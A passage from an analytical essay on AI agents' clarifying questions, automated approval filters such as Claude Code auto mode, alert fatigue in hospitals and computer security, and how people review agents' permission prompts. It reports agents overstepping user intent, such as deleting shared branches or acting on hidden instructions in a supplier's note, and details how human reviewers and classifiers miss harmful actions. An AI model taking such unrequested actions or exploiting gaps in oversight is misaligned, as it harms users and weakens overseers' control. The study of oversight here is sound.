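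These figures rest on only 18 task-model combinations for goals and 28 for inputs, and the pattern doesn't hold everywhere. In code repair, agents that learned the goal 90% of the way through a task still succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 46% for agents that never learned it.

The study also let three models choose when to ask questions in 100 sessions of office work each. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through. The tests with software tools suggest that a question about the goal has lost most of its value by then.

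An agent discovers many gaps only as it works, so it can't ask everything at the start. It does better to check the goal immediately and raise other questions as it finds them. The operator therefore gets questions throughout the task and can't answer them all in one sitting.

### Rewarding useful questions

Researchers have trained models to select better questions by rewarding the ones that turn out to help. Trinh and colleagues gave Qwen3 32B 0.3 points for each question that targeted a blocker and deducted 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a task, the model earned up to one more point, depending on the share of blockers it had found. Even without this final reward, asking a question raises the expected score whenever it has more than a 25% chance of targeting a blocker.

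Training improved the precision and recall of the model's questions on new database and software tasks, and the model also solved more of the tasks. Training on only one of the two kinds of task also improved the model's questions on the other, though by less. Part of the skill therefore seems to be general, such as recognising when searching will not turn up the missing information. This is a modest test of generality, however, because both kinds of task are technical and the annotators followed the same rules for both.

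A list of blockers isn't the only way to judge a question. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* presents CIGAsk, a training method that measures how much the user's reply helps a model predict the right answer:

gain = ln P(right answer, given the reply) − ln P(right answer, without the reply)

If the reply raises the probability from 20% to 80%, the gain is ln 4, or about 1.39. If the reply only repeats the original request, the gain is close to zero. A fixed copy of the model calculates both probabilities, so the standard stays the same throughout training.

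This reward teaches the model how to ask, but not when. CIGAsk therefore adds a second reward based on people's labels of which requests are ambiguous. The model gains 0.3 points for asking about an ambiguous request and loses 0.3 for failing to ask about one or for asking about a clear one. With both rewards, a 7-billion-parameter model asked about 87.3% of the ambiguous requests in a collection of financial questions, compared with 17.1% without the second reward.

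The trained model also asked questions about 26% of the clear requests. About 16% of requests in the collection are ambiguous, so out of 1,000 requests it would ask questions about 140 ambiguous ones and 218 clear ones, and about 61% of its questions would be unnecessary. If only 1% of the requests were ambiguous, that share would be about 97%. This is the problem described earlier, in which a filter's error rate stays the same while relevant ambiguities become rarer.

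*CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures a question's usefulness by having an agent complete a task several times after asking the question and several times without asking it. Every run starts from the same point in the conversation, with the same hidden user goal. The question's value is the difference between the two average results. This is the value of information again, but measured from outcomes instead of calculated from a prior.

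Suppose an agent has to choose between two flights with the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the user prefers would tell it something about the user but wouldn't help it choose, whereas asking when the user has to arrive may settle the choice. In all six settings Huang and colleagues compared, choosing which questions to try out in training by their effect on the result worked better than choosing them by how much they revealed about the user. On a travel-planning test, their agent scored 63.7%, compared with 50.5% for the best alternative.

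The value of a question also depends on how well the agent would do without it. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time when it asks a question and 50% when it doesn't, the question is worth 30 percentage points. If further training raises its success rate without the question to 75%, the question is worth only five. Huang and colleagues therefore keep updating their estimates during training. In this respect, greater capability can give a system a reason to ask less.

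Both methods require the right result to be known in advance. CIGAsk needs the correct answer and people's labels, and it relies on the labellers' judgement of what is ambiguous, so it may work less well for people who phrase their requests differently. CLEAT needs a known goal to score the result against, and it chooses from a fixed set of questions. Researchers can meet these conditions when they write the tasks and simulate the users, but not when operators don't yet know how they would want a new ambiguity resolved.

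### A filter in everyday use

People can also write down in advance what matters. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes a filter for approval requests that works this way. In auto mode, a classifier built on a language model makes most of the decisions that Claude Code would otherwise leave to the user. Claude Code can read files without a check, and can also edit files inside the project folder, where users can review the changes later. The classifier judges the remaining actions, such as running commands or changing files elsewhere.

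The classifier checks what an action would really do and whether the user authorised it. Its input includes the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, which might bias its decision. Anthropic's staff wrote more than 20 rules about what to block, including destroying data permanently, weakening security and interfering with other people's work. Much of the classifier's information about what people care about therefore comes directly from people.

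In one incident Anthropic recorded, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent found branches on the shared server that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them, but the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Auto mode should block such a command, because the request was vague and the deletion couldn't be undone.

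Anthropic tested the filter on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped what its user wanted. A quick first check blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the overstepping ones. A slower second check then reconsidered everything the first had flagged. Together, the two checks blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions but missed 17% of the overstepping ones. Since there were only 52 overstepping cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

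Suppose that ten out of 10,000 actions overstep. At these rates, the full filter would stop about eight of them and also block about 40 harmless actions. The first check alone would block about 850 harmless actions. The second check therefore spares people and agents hundreds of needless interruptions, but it also lets more harmful actions through.

When an action is blocked in auto mode, Claude looks for a safer way to continue, and the system usually asks the user only after repeated blocks. Anthropic doesn't recommend auto mode as a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

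In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said earlier as covering the action. In the case of the branches, it would recognise that the deletion was permanent but treat "clean up" as permission for it. Such a system knows that people care about losing their work, which is the knowledge premise 4 says it needs. It doesn't ask because it wrongly treats the question as one the user has already answered. Better knowledge of what people value in general wouldn't correct this mistake, because the mistake is about what one person meant by a few words.

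### Ambiguities that no one has listed

We learn less from these studies about ambiguities that people haven't thought of. HiL-Bench accepts a blocker only if a reasonable engineer might think of it. Vijayvargiya and colleagues call a question unanswerable if the full report doesn't contain the answer, and a report contains only what someone thought to write down. Under either standard, a question that revealed a new concern would probably count as a bad one.

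Training with such standards could even discourage the questions that Soares thought most important. Suppose his system were trained with HiL-Bench's rewards, and the annotators, like Soares's programmers, had thought the question of whether the people in a good outcome need brains too obvious to list. The system would lose 0.1 points each time it asked.

Giving a system more facts about its operator may not be enough either. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the user's profile, it still did worse on tasks that simulated users had reworded than on the originals. A profile might list someone as retired without showing which details of a booking matter to them.

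But many new ambiguities involve familiar concerns. If a command written after Anthropic drew up its rules would destroy data, the classifier can still judge it by that effect. A system that invents a new paint can ask whether the operator minds that the paint is poisonous, because people have long objected to poison. This knowledge should remain useful as systems do more unfamiliar things, as long as they can connect what they are doing to something people are known to care about. If a distinction has no such connection, a system trained on past judgements has little basis for deciding whether to ask about it.

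## How frequent alerts wear down attention in medicine and computer security

A filter helps only if operators read the queries that get past it. Clinicians override most drug-safety alerts, and Windows Vista users approved about nine in ten permission prompts. These responses were often sensible, because many of the alerts were unnecessary, but in some experiments people also ignored warnings they had been told to heed. These findings apply more to approval requests than to clarifying questions, since a person can usually dismiss an alert with one click.

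### Five causes of query fatigue

Query fatigue has at least five causes. They often occur together, but each calls for a different remedy.

| Cause | What produces it | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Seeing the same thing repeatedly | Fewer repeats, or a changing appearance |
| Loss of vigilance | Watching for a long time | Breaks and shorter shifts |
| Overload | More alerts than a person has time to consider | Fewer alerts, or more people |
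| Learned distrust | Experience that most alerts are false | More accurate alerts |
| Rare targets | Hardly ever finding a real problem | Practice cases with feedback |

Habituation occurs when the brain responds less to something it has met before, and it can happen even if every alert is accurate. Distrust develops when earlier alerts have proved unreliable. A nurse who distrusts an alarm may hear it and decide not to get up, so changing the sound would make little difference.

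The psychologist Norman Mackworth showed in 1948 that vigilance declines over time. People watched a clock hand for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half-hour and about a quarter after that. This task is more like monitoring an agent continuously than answering a few queries a day.

### What one real case in 500 teaches

Suppose a hospital's software checks 10,000 prescriptions, of which two are dangerous. It flags both, along with 10% of the harmless ones, for a total of about 1,000 alerts. An alert's predictive value, the chance that it is real, is then only about one in 500, or 0.2%, even though the software caught both dangerous prescriptions and correctly passed 90% of the harmless ones.

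A doctor who gets 20 of these alerts a day will see a real one about every 25 working days. The chance that the first 100 are all false is

(499/500)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82,

or 82%. A doctor who dismisses every alert will be right 99.8% of the time, and may never hear about the patient for whom this was a mistake. Experience therefore teaches the doctor that the alerts are worthless.

That lesson can be wrong. If missing a real case is 1,000 times as bad as having to read one alert, then reading all 500 is worth it. If it is only 100 times as bad, reading them all isn't worth it. The doctor's experience is the same in both situations, because it shows how often alerts are real but not how much a missed one matters.

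People also tend towards probability matching, responding to a signal about as often as it has proved real. Someone who did exactly this would respond to one alert in 500, with almost no chance that it was the real one. To make one alert in ten real, the hospital would have to remove 98% of the false alerts without losing any real ones.

### Workload, volume and repetition in clinics

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested some of these explanations against each other. They analysed the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City from 2010 to mid-2013. The clinicians had received about 1.27 million reminders, such as those for vaccines or cancer screening, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders. Clinicians accepted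 fewer than 1% of the drug alerts, so a decline would have been hard to measure, and the clearest results concern the reminders.

The rate at which clinicians accepted reminders did not detectably vary with how many patients they saw or how many appointments they had. But the rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder per appointment, and 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient in the same year.

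If the first of these associations is causal, adding reminders can reduce the total number that clinicians act on. The starting values in the table are close to the typical clinician's, and each step applies the 30% reduction.

| Reminders per appointment | Share accepted | Accepted per appointment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20% | 0.60 |
| 4 | 14% | 0.56 |
| 5 | 9.8% | 0.49 |
| 6 | 6.9% | 0.41 |

The study compared clinicians without changing which reminders they received, so those who received more may have received less useful ones. Ancker and colleagues couldn't check a million alerts by hand, so they counted repeats, which are often uninformative. The effect of repeats is also ambiguous, because a clinician who ignores one may be habituated to it or may remember having already dealt with it.

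To look for habituation directly, the researchers followed six new reminders over time. Responses to only one, about flu vaccination, peaked early and then fell, probably because patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere. But in an earlier randomised study that the paper cites, doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

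Clinicians have kept accepting some other alerts at a steady rate for years. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) examined 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes slow the breakdown of some common painkillers. Clinicians accepted 60% to 66% of them each year from 2020 to 2024. They accepted only 40% of the alerts for patients who had taken such painkillers before, and the study's counts imply that they accepted 96% of the rest. The alerts seem to have worked when they gave clinicians new information.

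### Why an override may be the right response

Clinicians override most drug-safety alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review by Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), found average override rates between 46% and 96%. But the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100% across the studies reviewed, so a 90% override rate at a hospital could mean that the doctors are exhausted or that the alerts are bad.

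The review *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) makes the same distinction. An override may mean that an alert was a duplicate, came at the wrong moment or concerned a known exception. The review recommends that hospitals also track the reasons for overrides and what happens to patients afterwards. In the study *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025), clinicians overrode 60% of alerts about high blood pressure in people with kidney disease. The reason they gave most often, that they would measure the blood pressure again, does not suggest carelessness.

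A lack of complaints can also be misleading. One clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) said the hospital's alerts were so ineffective that staff didn't rely on them, "so there's no fatigue involved there".

False alarms can teach people a lasting distrust of alerts. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reviewed 48 studies that examined alerts from patient-worn devices, and 30 reported mainly negative effects. Some staff ignored alarms that could have meant a patient was deteriorating, and others switched them off. Both reactions are signs of this distrust, and the remedy is a more accurate device.

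### What happens when hospitals cut alerts

Removing unhelpful alerts can make people more responsive to the rest, though the gains are sometimes small. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital that removed irrelevant drug-interaction alerts, after which its pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025) describes a medical centre where doctors and nurses received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. A redesign cut the number of alerts by 75%. If the redesign kept every significant alert, the proportion that were significant rose from 8% to about a third.

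A higher acceptance rate doesn't prove that patients are safer, because a hospital can also raise it by deleting an unpopular but important alert. A randomised trial in Dutch intensive care units looked at what patients received. *The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring* (Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2019) describes the trial's design. Units switched at different times from standard alerts to ones tailored to intensive care, which turned off alerts about drug combinations that pose little risk there.

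The study, published in *The Lancet* in 2024, covered nine units and 9,887 patients. With the tailored alerts, patients received 12% fewer high-risk drug combinations, relative to the number of drugs given. Fewer alerts therefore led to safer prescribing, although the main measure was the use of risky combinations, not the injuries they caused.

Hospitals can also sort alerts into tiers by severity. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026), a study of one hospital, found that 97% of mandatory alerts led to a prescription being intercepted, compared with 54% of warnings and 1% of reminders. The tiers covered different kinds of problem, so these figures don't show how much the tiering itself achieved. But the lowest tier accomplished little, with about 100 reminders for each prescription intercepted.

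The evidence for such remedies is still limited. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) reports that tiering, requiring a reason for each serious override, and suppressing alerts with machine learning have each shown promise at single sites. It also cites a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than ten. That study relied partly on the nurses' ratings of themselves and measured them at only one point in time.

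### Habituation to security warnings

Laboratory studies show how quickly habituation can begin. For *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) scanned people's brains as they viewed computer security warnings. Activity in the areas that process images dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared, and fell further after that. The monthly averages in the clinical study would not reveal a change that fast.

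In one experiment in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018), 15 people viewed warnings in a brain scanner on five consecutive days while a camera tracked their eyes. Their attention declined within each day and recovered only partly overnight. It declined more slowly for "polymorphic" warnings, whose appearance varied through colours, symbols or movement.

The second experiment measured behavior. For three weeks, 102 students installed and rated apps on their own phones, seeing about five permission warnings each weekday. The researchers told them to reject any app that asked for one of four dangerous permissions, such as deleting their photos, and checked that they knew the list. Students whose warnings always looked the same rejected 87% of the dangerous apps at the start and 55% at the end. For students whose warnings changed appearance, the rate fell from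 87% to 76%.

Both groups saw the same kinds of permissions, so the 21-point difference at the end is good evidence of habituation. The group that saw changing warnings still fell 11 points, which may have other causes. About two-thirds of the warnings listed only harmless permissions, and nothing bad happened to students who installed a dangerous app, so some students may have learned that the warnings didn't matter.

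Habituation can also spread from one message to another. In *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) had 600 people sort pictures of Batman into drawings and photographs. Some saw a security message after the first picture. Others first had to dismiss 14 routine notifications about their score. When the security message was a permission request that looked much like these notifications, about 25% of the first group clicked through it, compared with 46% of the second. For two security messages that looked different from the notifications, the groups did not detectably differ.

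General tiredness doesn't seem to explain this result. Some participants saw a picture of a yellow duck instead of the security message, and those who had dismissed 14 notifications responded to it no faster than those who hadn't. A later paper with the same main title, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), confirmed the effect in two field experiments and a brain-imaging study. It found that designers can reduce the effect by making warnings look different or require a different kind of response.

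This may help explain why Ancker and colleagues found so little habituation. The clinicians' employer had used the same records system since 2003. If the six new reminders looked like the old ones, the clinicians may already have been habituated to them when they were introduced.

### Windows Vista's permission prompts

Microsoft ran into the problem on a much larger scale. Windows Vista asked for permission before any program changed the system, such as by installing software or turning off the firewall. In 2008 Ben Fathi, a Microsoft vice president, published the company's data on these prompts in *User Account Control*. In the first months after Vista's release, people saw at least one prompt in half of their sessions. One user complained of being asked "if I want to do what I just told the computer to do".

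Software companies rewrote their programs to need fewer permissions, and the number of programs and tasks that triggered prompts fell from 775,312 to 168,149. After Vista's first major update, people saw prompts in only a third of their sessions. But they were no more selective, approving 91% of prompts after the update compared with 89% before it.

Microsoft worried that people were clicking out of habit. The approval rate alone can't establish this, because most prompts followed something the user had just chosen to do, and approving them was correct. A laboratory study gives better evidence of a problem, since only 13% of participants could explain in any detail why they were seeing a prompt, and some didn't remember seeing one. With new designs that showed where a file came from and who had published it, 83% could explain the prompt. Unlike a change of colour, these details could help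 people decide.

For Windows 7, Microsoft removed some prompts and let users choose how often Windows would notify them. Microsoft's *Changes in User Account Control* lists tasks that no longer needed approval, including installing updates and hardware drivers from Microsoft's update service. The company expected users to see 29% fewer prompts, according to Computerworld's *Windows 7 will nag users 29% less often, Microsoft claims*. That figure doesn't measure whether people judged the remaining prompts any better.

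### Warnings that people heed

People do pay attention to some warnings. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, recorded responses to more than 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome. The table shows how often people clicked through to the website anyway.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing (a site that tricks people into giving away information) | 9.1% | 18.0% |
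| Certificate error (the browser can't confirm the site's identity) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

The warnings about malware and phishing were almost never false, and most people obeyed them. Certificate errors often have an innocent cause, such as a badly configured website. An earlier study found that a fifth of the thousand most popular secure sites triggered one by mistake. The pattern is consistent with people learning to distrust warnings that are often false, although the warnings also differed in design and in the kind of danger involved.

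Frequency also seems to matter. In Chrome, the most common certificate error made up 56% of the total, and people clicked through it 82% of the time. Expired certificates made up 18% of the total, and people clicked through them only 57% of the time and took longer to do so. Chrome also showed the same warning on every visit to a site, whereas Firefox could remember that the user had accepted it, so repetition may explain some of the difference between the browsers.

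Making a warning harder to dismiss didn't reliably help. Chrome users had to click twice to get past a malware warning and Firefox users only once, but Chrome users got past it more often. But when Google later redesigned Chrome's certificate warning, using layout and colour to steer people towards the safe choice, the share who heeded it rose from 37% to 62%.

### Missing what rarely appears

Even someone who looks at every case can miss a problem because it is rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They gave up searching sooner when tools were rare.

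Later experiments tested whether people made these errors because they failed to see the target or because they gave the wrong response by accident. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff (2007) let people correct their previous answer, and the effect largely disappeared. Michael Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that it returned with more complicated images, even when people could correct themselves. An undo button may therefore be enough only for easy decisions.

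Experts are affected too. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) mixed 50 breast X-rays showing cancer and 50 normal ones into a clinic's ordinary work, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same 100 images as a single set, half of them showing cancer, they missed 12%.

This could make a more reliable AI system harder to supervise. Suppose an operator reviews 10,000 approval requests and misses bad ones at the rates Wolfe and colleagues measured. If a tenth of the requests are bad, the operator misses 160 of 1,000. If a better system reduces the share of bad requests to one in a hundred, the operator misses 30 of 100. The improvement still prevents a lot of harm, but it cuts bad requests by a factor of ten and missed ones by a factor of only about five.

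Airport screeners rarely see real weapons, so airports insert fictional ones into X-ray images and tell screeners afterwards whether they caught them. An operator's employer could likewise plant harmful requests that the AI system will never carry out. If one real request in 500 is harmful, adding nine planted ones to every 500 would raise the share of harmful requests to about one in 51. At two minutes per request, reviewing the planted ones would take the operator 18 minutes, compared with nearly 17 hours for the other 500.

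## How people answer frequent approval requests from AI agents

People approve most of what AI agents ask to do. In a controlled experiment by Anthropic, which makes the agent involved, 1,053 testers also approved most of the dangerous requests. In independent tests, people caught a larger share of these but still allowed many actions they should have stopped.

### One dangerous command per session

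Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. The researchers also gave the same commands to auto mode's automated approval check.

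| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 (11%) | 1,053 |

The check and the testers together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone, because the testers caught about 5% of the commands that the check missed.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The check's catch rate stayed the same. The testers' decline looks like query fatigue, but testers who clicked through quickly may also have reached more prompts, so less careful testers would have seen more of the late commands. Fatigue can't fully explain why testers missed dangerous commands, since they approved about five out of six even early in a session.

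The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little reason to worry about the commands. A developer whose own files were at risk might have read more closely. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care, and the planted command probably didn't fit the task, which should have made it easier to notice.

Anthropic was also studying its own product, and the result favoured a feature it was about to make the default. In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the independent programmer Willison (2026) accepted that constant approval requests don't lead to safe behaviour, but pointed out that the check still missed 11% of the commands. Willison also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims that auto mode resists malicious instructions hidden in what an agent reads.

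### What users do outside the experiment

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most requests are harmless, so this rate alone is weak evidence about how carefully users read the prompts. The same is true of approval rates for Windows Vista's prompts.

The permissions that users grant in advance are better evidence that many don't want to review each action. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let Claude run certain shell commands without asking. Many of these rules covered programs such as Python, which can run almost anything. Sixty-two percent of users had either told Claude to stop asking about shell commands or used a mode that skips permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode.

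*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems involving AI agents and users' files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt gave too little information to judge the action. Some cases involved both.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A language model graded how much harm each session had caused and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

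This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose which mode to work in. For *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed engineers at three companies on behalf of Anthropic. One of them used auto mode for most work but went back to checking each action by hand on live infrastructure. If many users do the same, serious accidents will be more common in manual sessions even when users review actions carefully. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged, so they aren't accident rates for all sessions.

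### Independent studies of approval

People did better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's requests. Participants who had to decide on every action still approved 40% of those seven.

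Not all of these approvals were mistakes. The agent's call to an airport to confirm a flight was outside its instructions, but 88% of these participants approved it, perhaps because it seemed helpful. Only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

Yan also tested whether people become more selective when they receive fewer prompts. For a second group, a language model approved eight of the requested actions and left ten decisions to the participant, including all seven that went too far. Participants approved those seven actions 46% of the time. Participants in a third group wrote their own rules in advance and received an average of 10.9 prompts. Most of these rules required the agent to ask, and participants approved 67% of its requests for actions that went too far. Fewer prompts therefore didn't improve people's decisions, but the sessions were probably too short for much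 fatigue to develop.

The information in an approval prompt can strongly affect whether people spot a harmful request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals. The agent builds a file from the raw invoices and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, and only the earlier steps show that the file came from the raw invoices. In the study, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful, using one of four kinds of prompt.

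| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

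The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. But the larger improvement from the first row to the third suggests that people approve some harmful requests because they can't see what is wrong. Better prompts take longer to read. An operator could answer about 220 of the short prompts in an hour, but about 110 of the last kind.

Harmful requests were far more common in this study than in ordinary work. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes a browser game where this was also true. Players made 409,000 decisions under time pressure, knowing that some commands were threats. About a third of the commands were threats, and players missed a third of those. They missed only 12% of the obviously destructive commands, but 65% of players approved a routine-looking command that ran a script sending data to an outside server, even though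 the log above the prompt showed the script. Also, 45% blocked a harmless command that deleted old build files.

Players in the game caught a much larger share of threats than Anthropic's testers did. People searching X-ray images miss more targets when targets are rare, and the same effect could explain this difference. But the players had also been told to look for threats, and the testers hadn't.

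### Knowing the risk doesn't ensure care

Developers' own accounts suggest that knowing about the dangers isn't enough to make them review agents' actions closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who used coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. So did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Among developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents, the figure was 70%, compared with 43% among the others. Heavier use didn't seem to explain the difference.

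Salerno, Gao and colleagues found similar habits when they surveyed software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 48% reported reading requests carefully, 34% skimming them and 21% approving them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 77% looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, so many people seem to save their attention for requests that look risky.

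That strategy fails when a harmful action looks ordinary. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people did realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with agents that an attacker had secretly manipulated. Only 8.6% noticed anything wrong, and 2.7% correctly identified the attack.

Making an agent's work easier to inspect can also make people more confident without improving their judgement. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a new display with 12 people. The display helped participants find errors faster, but their final accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than people using the old display were.

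*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) found a clearer benefit from supervision. Participants were less likely to fall for manipulative website designs in 14 of 16 tasks when they supervised an agent. They often avoided the designs by stopping the task when the agent did something unexpected. But they paid less attention to the rest of the page and could miss manipulation outside the agent's path.

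### When dropping dangerous requests catches more of them

A filter that hides some dangerous requests from operators can still increase the number they catch, if it makes them more attentive to the rest. Suppose a filter approves most harmless requests automatically but also wrongly approves 10% of the dangerous ones. If it misses a share m and people catch a share h of the dangerous requests that reach them, the total share caught is

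(1 − m) × h

The table applies this formula to an example of 1,000 dangerous requests, using the catch rates from the start and end of sessions in Anthropic's experiment.

| | Reach the operator | Operator's catch rate | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |
| Filter, and attention recovers | 900 | 17% | 153 |
| Filter, but attention doesn't recover | 900 | 5% | 45 |

If reviewers' attention recovers, the filter raises the share of dangerous requests caught from 5% to 15.3%. The filter would still help if it missed up to about 70% of them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a mathematical model of a reviewer who tires, and similarly finds that sending too many actions to a person can reduce safety.

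The gain depends entirely on people becoming more attentive when they receive fewer prompts, but Yan's participants didn't become more selective. Even in the best case here, 847 of the 1,000 dangerous requests go ahead. An automated check that blocks dangerous actions itself, at the 89% rate in Anthropic's experiment, would let 110 through.

### Automated approval becomes the default

Anthropic took the second approach. On 14 August 2026 it began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same default for most Claude apps. If auto mode's check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval.

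The operator then has to judge some of the hardest requests. In the experiment, testers approved about 85% of the commands that the check would have blocked. Unlike the testers, a real operator would at least have the warning that the check had just blocked several actions.

Seeing an agent make an obvious error may not keep people alert for long. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks in which an agent's code sometimes contained an error that the supplied tests didn't catch. Participants fixed 12 of 24 such errors when the previous task had involved an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when the agent had completed a task correctly in between. These numbers are small. Overall, people fixed 39% of the hidden errors, and when they didn't, they were usually highly confident that the code was right.

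Operators may also know less about what the agent has been doing. According to Vorwerck, Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default. An operator who returns after several hours to an approval request is in much the same position as the person in Yudkowsky's example who is asked only the hundredth question.

Operators still decide what the agent should do, set limits on it and check the results. Some of the engineers Vorwerck interviewed banned the most dangerous commands, and two kept control of messages or code reviews that went to other people. Such choices can matter more than how closely people watch the agent. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of ways to supervise computer-using agents, in which the method affected which problematic actions people encountered more than how well they corrected them.

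### Why people reject more plans than steps

Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its permission requests. People may read plans more carefully because there are fewer of them and they come before the work starts. Operators are also well placed to judge whether a plan describes the work they wanted. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers' most common reason for stepping in was that an agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%, versus 34% for a risky or destructive command).

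But a plan also contains more to object to. If a plan has 16 steps, and a user would object to each one 3% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of at least one objection is

1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.39,

or 39%. The difference in rejection rates could therefore arise even if people looked no more closely at each step of a plan than at a single request. Rejecting a plan may also just be a way to ask for changes.

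People can also review plans carelessly. For *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners. Six skimmed plans, limited their reading time or moved quickly through the review. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the work or expected to check the result. The researchers then built a tool that separates a plan's assumptions and important decisions from its technical details. In a test with 16 developers, those using the tool focused more on what the software should do and how to verify it, but their reviews took longer.

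Approving a plan can't protect against everything that happens afterwards. In Hossain and colleagues' example, the agent starts work, reads a supplier's note, and follows instructions hidden in it to copy the raw invoices, so the original plan could have been sound. Operators can also check the work at a few points along the way. In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that these checks made tasks about 14% faster than a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them.

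## Why operators may be unable to answer questions about concepts they lack

A concept gap occurs when a query depends on a distinction that the operators have no concept for. Asking less often doesn't close the gap, and neither does filtering queries better, because the query may be the one the operators would most want to see if they understood it.

### When labels lose their meaning

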